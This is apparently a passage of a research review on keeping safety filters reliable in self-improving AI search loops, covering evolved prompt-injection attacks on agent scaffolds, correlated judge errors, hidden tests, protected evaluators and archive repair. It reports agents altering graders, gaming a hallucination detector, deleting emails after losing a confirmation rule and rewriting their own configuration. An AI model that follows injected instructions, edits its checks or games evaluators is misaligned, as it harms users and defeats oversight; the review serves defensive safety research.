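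*Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated the cycle for AI agents that read emails, web pages and other text from strangers. An attacker can hide instructions in such text, and an agent that follows them may leak data or misuse a tool. The scaffold serves as the filter here because it controls what the model reads and can check its actions. The search has three stages.

1. One language model diagnoses the failures of a stored scaffold, and another writes a changed version. The new version can become a parent only if it keeps at least 80% of the original scaffold's successes on every measure of useful work.
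2. A second pair of models rewrites the hidden instructions in cases that a scaffold had handled safely. The program keeps a new attack only if it succeeds and the agent still completes the user's task.
3. The search for scaffolds resumes, with the new attacks added to the tests.

The agent's model, its tools and the scoring never change. The 80% rule prevents a scaffold from becoming safe by doing nothing, which is a risk here. When Wang and colleagues ran CaMeL, an existing defence, with the same model, it stopped all 560 attacks in the benchmark but completed none of the 60 ordinary tasks.

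The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini on this benchmark, AgentDyn.

| Measure | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 282 of 560 | 17 of 560 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 27 of 60 | 28 of 60 |
| User tasks completed during an attack | 202 of 560 | 219 of 560 |
| Attackers' goals completed when a user openly asks for them | 28 of 28 | 25 of 28 |

The last row checks whether the scaffold has merely lost the ability to do what attackers want. It lost a little of it.

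To measure what the new attacks contributed, the researchers continued the search from the same saved state with and without them. With them, the search found four sufficiently useful scaffolds that let through at most 32 of the 560 attacks. Without them, it found one. The gap was larger among scaffolds at least as useful as the winner, where the best let through 17 attacks when the search included the new attacks and 146 when it didn't. But the winner, which set this usefulness threshold for both searches, came from the search with the new attacks.

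An equal number of attacks written by fixed rules also led to a scaffold that let through only 3.0% of the benchmark's attacks, though that scaffold did less useful work. Much of the security gain may therefore come from fresh test cases, whether or not they adapt to the scaffold.

### How far the labels and the gains can be trusted

AgentDyn is easy to label because separate programs check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. The second benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, covers 2,000 cases with a wider range of risks and relies on a language-model judge. On this benchmark, the share of responses judged unsafe fell from 82.6% to 62.0%, while helpfulness fell from 54.8% to 48.3%. The same frozen judge guided the search and scored the result, so some of the improvement could come from unsafe responses that the judge missed.

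Even with reliable labels, results on the benchmark's own attacks can overstate how well a scaffold works. Wang and colleagues moved the evolved scaffolds to a different model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, without further changes. The scaffold they reported as the best compromise let through 5 of the 560 benchmark attacks (0.9%), but 15 of the 82 evolved ones (18%). The evolved attacks were bound to be harder, because the program had kept only attacks that beat some earlier scaffold. These attacks had also been used to guide the third stage, so they were not a held-out test.

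The experiment ran the cycle once and did not include a new search for attacks on the final scaffold. Rainbow Teaming did this kind of test and found that its retrained chatbot was still vulnerable.

The cycle also takes a lot of compute. A full AgentDyn evaluation of one scaffold involves 648 episodes with up to 16 model calls each, or up to 10,368 calls, not counting the 82 evolved attacks. A loop that generates new kinds of robot or research code would need someone to write the checks that AgentDyn already provides.

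### Several judges and their disagreement

If different filters have different blind spots, a candidate that exploits one filter should do badly with the others. The simplest way to use this is to average their scores. A more cautious rule subtracts a penalty when they disagree:

score = R − λD

R is the mean of the judges' scores, D is the average squared distance of those scores from the mean, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose three judges rate candidates for safety out of 10, and λ is 0.25.

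| Candidate | Judges' scores | Mean R | Disagreement D | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 3 | 7 | 8 | 5.0 |
| B | 7, 6, 5 | 6 | 0.67 | 5.8 |
| C | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 0 | 9.0 |

Candidate A has a higher mean than B but a lower final score, which is the right result if the third judge has detected a real danger. Candidate C gets a 9 whether it is safe or all three judges have missed the same problem.

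*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites Coste and colleagues (2024) as evidence that ensembles of reward models often reduce over-optimisation. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles did better than single reward models, and worked best when their members differed from the start of pretraining, not just in their final training. But some forms of reward hacking survived in every ensemble because all the members made similar errors.

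The reason is easiest to see by splitting each judge's error into a part c that all the judges share and a part u that is the judge's own. If these parts are independent, the error of the average over J judges has variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

while the expected disagreement is Var(u) × (J − 1)/J. Adding judges shrinks only the individual part, and disagreement measures only the individual part.

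If the shared variance is 1 and the individual variance is 4, a single judge has an error variance of 5, a panel of four has 2, and a panel of forty has 1.1. If the shared variance is 4 and the individual variance is 1, the panel of four agrees more but is less reliable. Its expected disagreement falls from 3 to 0.75, while its error variance rises from 2 to 4.25.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal the shared error. If every judge gives two extra points to programs with tidy comments, the scores are the same as if those programs really were two points safer. Distinguishing these cases requires outside evidence, such as a test that runs the programs.

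A longer search makes the problem worse. Their upper bound on how far the winner's score exceeds its true quality grows with √(log K) when the loop keeps the best of K candidates, so going from 10 candidates to 10,000 doubles the bound. To offset this, the panel's error variance would have to fall to a quarter of its original value, but in the first example extra judges could never reduce it from 2 to less than 1. The bound also assumes that the judges' errors keep behaving the same way while the search adapts to their scores, which may well be false in an open-ended loop.

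### How independent real judges are

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical guarantee for ensembles whose members are unbiased. But it warns that members fine-tuned from the same base model may develop correlated errors, in which case the ensemble repeats their shared mistakes.

Using models from different companies doesn't solve this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, with the majority answer of 100 people as the standard. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The effective number of independent votes was therefore

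9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

If the average correlation stayed the same, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single member was right on 71.8%.

For a safety filter, the most worrying result is that all nine judges were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items in Kohli's sample. Each model erred on roughly a third of the items, so if their errors were independent, all nine would be wrong together on only about one item in 20,000. A rule that rejected a candidate whenever any judge objected would still have missed those 51. Many of the items were ambiguous even to people, and the models included GPT-4o and other older systems, so the exact rate may not carry over to a current safety panel.

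The attacks from *Evolution Under Fire* suggest that scaffolds share weaknesses too. Wang and colleagues replayed the 82 evolved attacks on four scaffolds, and 43 succeeded against all four. If the scaffolds had failed independently, about 29 would have done so, given each scaffold's failure rate. One of the four was the original scaffold, so not all of them were strong defences.

Ensembles can still help somewhat. Afrin and Shihab had five reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. The answers came from a very small language model that was correct in only about 3% of its attempts. The best single reward model picked a correct answer for 7.5% of the problems, the plain average of all five for 10.0%, and an average with a penalty for uncertainty for 10.8%. A perfect judge would have picked a correct answer for about 37%. The differences between the selection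 rules were too small to show that any beat the plain average. The ensemble reduced inflated scores more clearly, but this was a single task with a weak generator.

Running five judges takes about five times as much computing as running one. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less, such as putting several small scoring heads on one shared network or averaging the parameters of several models into a single one. These designs probably make the judges less independent, since judges that share a network are likely to fail on the same inputs. Eisenstein and colleagues' best-performing ensembles needed a separately pretrained model for each member.

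A penalty for disagreement can also work against the loop's purpose. Judges often disagree most about candidates unlike their training data, so the penalty may push the search back towards familiar designs even when the new ones are safe.

### Distance, density and drug molecules

A filter can also refuse unfamiliar candidates. A *distance threshold* rejects a candidate that lies too far from the nearest training examples. A *density threshold* rejects a candidate with too few training examples nearby. Suppose 99 training examples lie between 0 and 10 on a line, and one lies at 50. A new candidate at 51 is 1 unit from its nearest neighbour, so it passes a distance limit of 2. A density rule that requires at least three examples within 5 units would reject it. The density rule is safer here because the one example near the candidate might be mislabelled.

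Chemists have long used such limits. In computer-aided drug design, a generator proposes molecules and a predictor estimates how strongly each one acts on a target, such as a protein. The *applicability domain* is the region of chemical space where the predictor should be reliable, usually because the molecules there resemble its training data. *Graph Machine Learning for Design of High-Octane Fuels* (2022) built this limit into a design loop for fuels by training a second model to recognise molecules unlike the predictor's training data.

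One version of the applicability domain uses almost the same formula as novelty search. Medina and Janet (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models*, take a molecule's mean distance from its five nearest neighbours in the training data and add a correction for how much those distances vary. Without the correction, this is Lehman and Stanley's sparseness score with the filter's training data in place of the archive. The applicability domain excludes molecules with large values, which novelty search rewards. The two conflict directly only when the archive and the training data cover the same region of chemical space.

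### A dispute over what the molecule search exploited

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, tested whether a search exploits its predictor. For each of three drug targets, they split the data in half and trained three classifiers to identify active molecules. The search maximised the score from one classifier, which was trained on the first half. The other two provided only control scores. One was trained on the same half with a different random seed, and the other was trained on the second half.

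The optimised score rose during the search, but the control scores lagged well behind and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search had exploited quirks of one classifier and its data. They suggested stopping the search when the control scores stop rising. This requires withholding part of the data from the main predictor, which weakens it, especially when data are scarce.

In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) replied that the experiment lacked a baseline, because nobody had checked whether the classifiers agreed about high-scoring molecules before the search began. They set aside a tenth of the original data, added close variants of those molecules, and found that the classifiers already disagreed. For one target, even the molecules with the highest optimisation scores, between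 0.5 and 0.6, scored below 0.2 with the classifier trained on the other half of the data.

They then calculated the range of control scores that this existing disagreement would produce as the optimised score rose. The control scores from the search did not fall below that range. In two new tests, where the classifiers agreed from the start, the gap between the optimised and control scores almost disappeared.

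The reply shows that a gap between scores is not enough to prove exploitation, but Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that exploitation may still have occurred. The original datasets were small, with as few as 40 active molecules among 842, so the predictors had little to learn from. The new tests started the search from molecules like those in the training data, whereas Renz and colleagues had used a random selection from a large chemical database. This may have reduced the gap by keeping the search close to familiar molecules. Even when all three classifiers agreed, the search produced molecules that chemists would reject, because the classifiers were not trained to detect those faults.

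The dispute affects which remedy to choose. If predictors disagree about familiar molecules, more data or a better predictor would help, but an applicability domain won't, because those molecules are already inside it.

### Searches that avoid uncertainty

Medina and Janet had a better standard for comparison, because they checked a predictor trained on 800 molecules against a stronger one trained on 36,220. When the search followed the weaker predictor alone, that predictor's estimates of activity rose but the stronger one's did not. The weaker predictor overestimated activity by an average of about 0.9 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly eightfold, and the error grew during the search.

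They tried two gentler alternatives to refusal. One added the predictor's certainty to the score, and the other made the generator learn less from molecules with uncertain predictions. In the best case, such guidance raised the share of predicted successes that were real from 0.5 to 0.75 and nearly doubled their number. Combining the two methods was sometimes too cautious and found far fewer successes. A second predictor judged which successes were "real", so the test would miss any errors the two predictors shared.

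Some of their results count against the first premise of the argument about safety filters. In an artificial test, they added random errors that grew with distance from the training data. The search drifted towards familiar molecules by itself, even though the loop applied some novelty pressure by penalising repeated core structures. They suggest that noisy regions give the generator an unstable signal to learn from. In the test with the weaker predictor, whose errors were mostly overestimates, the search moved towards uncertainty. A search may therefore be less drawn to unfamiliar molecules when a filter's errors on them are random than when they are consistently in the same direction.

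### What a strict limit shuts out

Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, and the filter is less accurate on candidates further from its training data. These numbers are illustrative. The last column counts safe, useful designs of a kind nobody has made before.

| Distance from training data | Candidates | Unsafe | False acceptance rate | Unsafe candidates passed | Useful new designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
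| 0 to 1 | 400 | 8 | 5% | 0.4 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 | 300 | 12 | 10% | 1.2 | 12 |
| 2 to 3 | 200 | 16 | 25% | 4.0 | 30 |
| Over 3 | 100 | 10 | 40% | 4.0 | 54 |

A builder who tolerates a false acceptance rate of at most 10% at any distance has to set the limit at 2. The expected number of unsafe candidates that pass falls from 9.6 to 1.6, but the search loses 84 of the 100 useful new designs. Moving the limit to 3 recovers 30 of those designs but raises the expected number of unsafe candidates that pass to 5.6. In a real loop, the search could lose more useful designs, because it can't build later candidates from refused ones.

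Pearce and Ibrahim (2025), in *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants*, measured this drawback in a search for new scent molecules. They counted a molecule as inside the domain if its structural similarity to the nearest training molecule was at least 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table covers generated molecules that contain rings and that the predictor rated almost certain to have a smell.

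| Kind of generated molecule | Number | Inside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a training molecule | 423 | 100% |
| Variant of a core structure in the predictor's training data | 3,291 | 81.2% |
| Core structure found only in the generator's training data | 258 | 50.8% |
| Core structure found in none of the reference collections | 2,499 | 35.4% |
| Core structure found only in an outside catalogue of scents | 294 | 33.0% |

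The core structures in the last row occur in real scent molecules that neither model was trained on, yet the limit would exclude two thirds of the candidates that have them. Pearce and Ibrahim did not test whether predictions were worse outside the domain, so the table shows how many candidates the limit would exclude but not whether excluding them would help.

The predictor's confidence could not have replaced the limit, because the average predicted probability of a smell was almost as high outside the domain (0.78) as inside it (0.82). The image classifiers similarly remained confident about patterns very different from any photograph.

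The limit also doesn't measure danger. Pearce and Ibrahim separately screened for highly reactive chemical groups, and 81.1% of the molecules they caught were inside the domain. The predictor had learned to recognise smells, so a molecule could be familiar to it and still be unsafe to inhale. A safety filter has the same weakness if its training data cover a kind of design but not how that design does harm.

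However, a candidate can be novel and still be familiar to the filter. About a quarter of the candidates were inside the predictor's domain but unlike the molecules in the other two collections. A builder can look for such candidates by measuring novelty against what people already know and familiarity against what the filter has learned.

The builder can also label candidates just outside the limit, retrain the filter and move the limit outwards. This combines refusal with retraining, but the number of labels needed may grow very quickly. The distance measure that Medina and Janet used has ten dimensions. If the training examples filled all ten evenly, doubling the domain's width in every dimension at the same density would take 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as many labelled examples.

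## Safer loops: hidden tests, protected evaluators and limits on novelty

Labelling enough examples to keep a filter accurate wherever a search goes may be too expensive. A builder can instead leave the filter as it is and change the loop around it, for example by hiding some tests from the search, moving the evaluator out of the candidates' reach or limiting how far new candidates may stray.

### How a hidden test wears out

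A held-out evaluator is trustworthy because its results have not influenced the search. This stops being true once a builder acts on them. If the best agent from a run fails a hidden security test and the builder takes the second best instead, the hidden test is now part of the selection process, and the second agent may have passed it by luck. After hundreds of such choices, the builder can end up selecting agents that benefit from errors in the hidden test, just as can happen with the visible one.

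Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes each, gave every example a random label, and held out half of the examples. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then built a classifier from 500 of them. No classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data, but this one scored over 63% on both halves because the analyst had used the held-out half to choose the attributes.

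Their remedy, the *reusable holdout*, limits how much each check reveals. In one version, Thresholdout, the analyst can access the hidden examples only through a program.

1. The analyst submits a candidate, and the program compares its scores on the visible and hidden examples.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the visible score. The analyst learns only that the score held up.
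3. If they differ by more, the program returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget B.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

With a threshold of 4 percentage points, this prevented the overfitting in the experiment, although the reported accuracy could still be off by up to 4 points. When 20 of the attributes did carry some information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

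Suppose the analyst makes m checks and wants every answer to be within τ of the truth, with a probability of at least 1 − β. The number of hidden examples this takes grows in proportion to

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min(B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))).

The number of checks affects how much hidden data is needed mainly through its logarithm, so checks that confirm the visible score use up very little of that data. The program has to limit the number of checks that expose overfitting because they use up far more.

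A simpler version, SparseValidate, reports only whether a candidate failed. Its guarantee holds if the number of failures stays within

B ≤ τ²n / ln m,

where n is the number of hidden tests. With 10,000 hidden tests, 1,000 checks and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula allows 14 failures. The search can learn about the hidden tests only through the record of verdicts, and with at most 14 failures in 1,000 checks there are at most 1,000¹⁴, or 10⁴², possible records. For any one record, the chance that the next candidate's hidden score is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁷, so even 10⁴² records leave a negligible total. If any mixture of passes and failures were possible, there would be about 10³⁰¹ records, and the argument would guarantee nothing.

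The tests therefore last longer when candidates fail them less often. A budget of 14 failures should be enough for all 1,000 checks if one in 100 fails, but it runs out after about 140 checks if one in ten does. With 1,000 hidden tests, the formula allows only one failure, and with 30, the size of each held-out set in Harmony Harness, it gives no guarantee at this tolerance.

These are worst-case guarantees, and real test sets may last longer. The constants in the Thresholdout proof are especially conservative. For the same 1,000 checks and 14 failures, with a 5% chance of error, they require about 24 million hidden examples. Dwork and colleagues do not intend those constants for direct use and chose looser settings for their own experiment.

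A reusable holdout suits filters that are part of the score or give feedback to the generator, because repeated verdicts do the most damage there. It can also protect a gate. But the proof assumes that the hidden tests are a random sample of the situations that matter. If none covers a particular danger, a candidate can earn an accurate hidden score and still be dangerous, so the method does not address distribution shift. An open-ended loop also has no final check, so its builder would have to keep supplying new tests. The experiments used synthetic data and a simple classifier, not a safety filter.

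### Safeguards the agent cannot edit

Hiding a test doesn't help if the candidate's own code produces the evidence the test checks, as happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination detector. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) lets an agent rewrite any part of its scaffold but keeps the safeguards in code that the agent can't change.

The scaffold starts as a single file of 49 lines. In each of the first five rounds, the agent attempts 60 tasks from five benchmarks, then reads the complete records of those attempts and edits the scaffold that runs it. The protected parts work as follows:

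- A fixed execution interface calls the model, runs its commands and records everything that happens.
- A separate check rejects any update that changes files outside the scaffold, adds too many lines or fails to complete a trial run.
- Isolated sandboxes contain the agent, and it has only limited network access while it edits.
- In the final evaluations, the reference answers and grading tests enter the environment only after the agent has finished.
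- A script then scans the records for signs of cheating, and other agents examine each flagged record. A confirmed case scores zero.

When the execution interface keeps the record, an agent can't remove the evidence against it. This remedy addresses one of the four filter positions, the one where candidates can edit the filter. The filter may still act as a gate or as part of the score, and it would still have all its blind spots.

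Xu confirmed no cases of cheating in the reported evaluations, which covered four models. But the evaluations weren't repeated without the safeguards, so the result doesn't show how much cheating they prevented. The test in Harmony Harness with writable scoring files is better evidence that protection matters, because scaffolds there altered the grader. In Xu, scaffolds still improved with the safeguards in place. With two of the four models, the evolved scaffolds scored about 5 percentage points higher than the original on held-out tasks, about as well as the coding agents that engineers had built for those models.

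A protected check can still be too weak. Xu's check accepts any scaffold that runs, whether or not it works better, and the scaffold that GPT-5.6 Luna evolved ended up 9.2 points below the original. The main cause was a feature that shortened the conversation history when it grew too long. Over several rounds, the agent cut the history this feature kept from 480,000 to 48,000 characters, which deleted the user's requests in tasks that involved a user.

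A safety instruction given in conversation could disappear in the same way. Sheth and colleagues describe a reported case in which the agent OpenClaw was supposed to ask for confirmation before acting on a user's inbox. When its working memory filled up, it shortened the history, lost that instruction and began deleting emails. The confirmation rule itself had to be in protected code, such as an execution interface that blocks deletion until the user agrees. Moving the evaluator out of the agent's reach would not have prevented the deletions.

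### Minimal criteria

The loop can also allow only candidates that meet certain conditions, called *minimal criteria*, to reproduce, and select among them only for novelty. Lehman and Stanley introduced minimal criteria in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* as an abstraction of natural evolution, in which every successful organism must survive and reproduce but can do so in many ways.

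*How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) also gives a practical reason for limiting novelty search. If a maze has an opening, pure novelty search gets lost, because robots can wander around outside and keep finding new places to stop. Requiring them to stay inside keeps the search on the interesting part of the problem.

A minimal criterion is a pass/fail test, so it is only as reliable as the rule or classifier that applies it. The research on minimal criteria is more useful for judging how strict the test can be before it ruins the search.

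Soros and colleagues tested this in Chromaria, a simulated world of coloured creatures. A creature can reproduce only if it settles where the ground's colours are similar enough to its own. The researchers varied the required similarity across 50 runs, each with 350,000 reproductions and lasting five to seven days.

| Required colour match | Runs |
|---|---|
| 95% | 10 |
| 87.5% | 20 |
| 75% | 10 |
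| No criterion | 10 |

Evolution stagnated both when the criterion was extremely strict and when there was none. Between these extremes, it could keep producing new forms in an orderly way. So a safety gate need not reduce novelty, and some restriction may even help the search. But the criterion concerned colour, so a builder can't use the results to decide where to set a threshold for danger.

Soros and colleagues also distinguish a criterion's strictness from the share of candidates that pass it. A population can adapt until most of its members meet a very strict criterion, while becoming more alike. A builder who watched only a safety gate's pass rate could miss this loss of diversity.

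Fixed criteria don't adapt as the search reaches new territory. In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) evolved mazes and maze-solving robots together. According to *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, a robot could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could if at least one robot solved it. A single run produced a wide range of mazes and successful robots.

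Sheth and colleagues suggest building safety constraints into this kind of search. If safety tests evolved alongside the candidates, they might keep up with distribution shift, which a fixed gate can't do. But the rule for mazes, which removes any maze that no robot can solve, would be dangerous if applied unchanged to safety tests. It would remove any test that every agent fails, and that test might reveal the most serious problem.

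*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), the language-model version of the method, has such a rule. It evolves models and tasks together, and discards both models that write gibberish and tasks that no model in the population can solve. That makes sense for finding capable models, since an impossible task gives the search no useful signal. But a safety test that every model fails may expose a shared fault, so a builder of safety tests would need another way to tell such a test from an impossible one.

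### Novelty near a safety limit

Sheth and colleagues make three further proposals for restricting the search. They present them as research directions and test none of them.

The first is a novelty measure that also accounts for how close a candidate is to a safety limit. In the earlier example, the archive has one candidate at each whole number from 0 to 10, and everything from 11 upwards is dangerous. One possible measure multiplies the ordinary novelty score by a safety factor, which is half the distance to the limit, capped at 1. Anything beyond the limit gets a factor of 0. The last column shows what happens if the system wrongly places the limit at 14.

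| Candidate's position | Ordinary novelty | Adjusted novelty, limit at 11 | Adjusted novelty, limit misjudged as 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 12 (dangerous) | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |

With the correct limit, the search ranks the candidate in the middle of the safe region highest, but with the wrong limit it picks the dangerous one, as ordinary novelty search would. The measure therefore removes the reward for approaching a gate only if the estimate of the limit is roughly right.

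The closest test is the six-legged robot's search for gaits, which had the advantage of a known boundary. For language-based systems, Sheth and colleagues suggest that a language model could estimate both novelty and risk, but this would again rely on a learned judge that makes errors.

Their second proposal is a *novelty budget*, a cap on how much successive candidates may differ. It would slow distribution shift and give people more time to examine changes, whatever the filter's position, but it would not limit the total distance travelled. If each candidate may move 0.5 units from its parent, a line of descendants starting at 10 can reach the danger at 11 in two steps. A distance threshold, which measures from a fixed set of examples, would stop this drift.

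Xu similarly limited new lines of code, with the limit falling from 500 in the first round to 100 in the fifth. In earlier trials without a limit, scaffolds had accumulated code that worked only for individual tasks, and the agent was still making large edits in the last rounds. The evidence that the limit helped is weak, because Xu ran no controlled comparison and the two GPT models stayed below the limit anyway.

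Lines of code are also a poor measure of how much behaviour changes. In a later round with a limit of 100 new lines, GPT-5.6 Sol added a rule that made one category of tasks impossible to complete. Its score on that benchmark was 38% afterwards, down from 47% two rounds earlier.

The third proposal is a set of constitutional rules that candidates must never violate. Rules that a program can check exactly would make good gates. A language model would have to judge compliance with the rest. Sheth and colleagues accept that no list of rules covers every unsafe behaviour. AgentBreeder took its safety questions from a constitution of this kind, but it used the answers as a score rather than a fixed requirement.

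### Repairing the archive

Some unsafe candidates will be accepted whatever the builder does, and the archive may already contain their descendants by the time anyone notices. Removing the unsafe candidates is then not enough. Gong and colleagues warn that their effects may survive in later versions, and that tracing them requires a record of each change's origin and independent tests of the descendants.

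Suppose an unsafe agent has three children, each of which has three of its own. If 80% of the offspring of unsafe parents and 10% of the offspring of safe parents are unsafe, as in the earlier example of inheritance, about 8 of the 12 descendants will be unsafe. Deleting only the ancestor leaves those 8 in the archive. Deleting the whole family also removes about 4 safe agents, so retesting each descendant is better if the builder has a test that detects the fault.

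The descendants of an unsafe candidate can also be hard to find. MAP-Elites discards an elite when a better one takes its cell, so the archive alone doesn't show which candidates came from the discarded one. When a language model reads the whole archive before writing a new agent, as in Hu and colleagues' search, any later design could have borrowed from the unsafe one, so it is safest to retest every agent written after it.

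The best evidence on repair comes from *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (October 2026), the permission-checking study in which updating the stored scores largely stopped the loop from selecting unsafe programs. In another experiment, with 72 runs, Zhang and colleagues again changed the permission rules partway through. They separated the choice of which program the model edits next from the choice of which program runs.

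All the programs had passed every test before the rules changed. Afterwards, 22 of the 24 written by GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe, while the original, unoptimised programs still worked correctly. The researchers then based each decision on either the old test results or the current tests. The table shows how many of the 72 runs ended with an unsafe program in use.

| Program to edit | Program to run | Unsafe on the main tests | Unsafe on separately written tests |
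|---|---|---|---|
| Old results | Old results | 22 | 23 |
| Current tests | Old results | 22 | 23 |
| Old results | Current tests | 0 | 2 |
| Current tests | Current tests | 0 | 0 |

Checking only the parent programs did not improve safety, because the loop kept running the old program no matter how good the new ones were. Checking the program in use removed the failures on the main tests, even when the model was still editing unsafe code. A builder with limited computing time should therefore retest the running program before any others.

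The choice of parent mattered more for recovery. The researchers took 42 programs that had become unsafe under ordinary editing and had three models try to repair them. After six rounds, 14 were still unsafe when the models edited the failed programs, compared with one when they edited the original program. The difference was largest for Qwen3 Coder, while Devstral 2 repaired all of its programs either way. Always returning to the original would lose the stepping stones that make an archive useful, so this approach suits repair better than search.

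Fallback programs also need retesting, since some that had passed the old tests failed the new ones. If no stored program passes, Zhang and colleagues recommend pausing until one does. In a larger experiment, runs that tested everything from the start, or that went back to a stored program after it passed the current tests, ended with fully correct programs and still cut the cost of the service by more than 43% on average, not counting the cost of the tests.

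Archive repair works wherever the filter is placed, because it corrects the stored results of the filter's mistakes. It needs a better test than the filter's, which the researchers could supply in these experiments because they had changed the rules themselves. In an ordinary loop, someone first has to discover that a stored candidate is unsafe.

### What human review costs

People can look for such mistakes by examining the candidates least like the filter's training data.

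In the earlier worked example, the later archive held 900 unfamiliar candidates, about 40 of them unsafe. If each review takes half an hour, checking 100 at random takes 50 hours and should find four or five of the unsafe ones, assuming the reviewer makes no mistakes. Checking all 900 takes 450 hours.

Sheth and colleagues suggest layers of oversight, in which a monitor that takes little compute screens everything and passes the worrying cases to a more capable supervisor. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of the unsafe candidates and 10% of the safe ones. People would then spend 59 hours reviewing 118 candidates and find 32 of the 40 unsafe ones. But all 40 have already passed the filter, and a monitor with similar weaknesses would flag far fewer of them.

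Xu recommends reviewing evolved code before use, but complex candidates take longer to review. After five rounds, the four models' scaffolds had between 221 and 1,086 lines. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, the longest would take more than five hours to read, and an archive of 200 scaffolds that size would take over 1,000 hours. Reading only the changes is quicker, but a reviewer may miss problems caused by several edits interacting.

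The number of reviewers also limits how fast the search can run if each candidate has to wait for approval. One person who spends half an hour on each can approve at most 16 in an eight-hour day. Reviewing candidates later avoids the wait but lets mistakes spread in the meantime. In another case reported by Sheth and colleagues, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.
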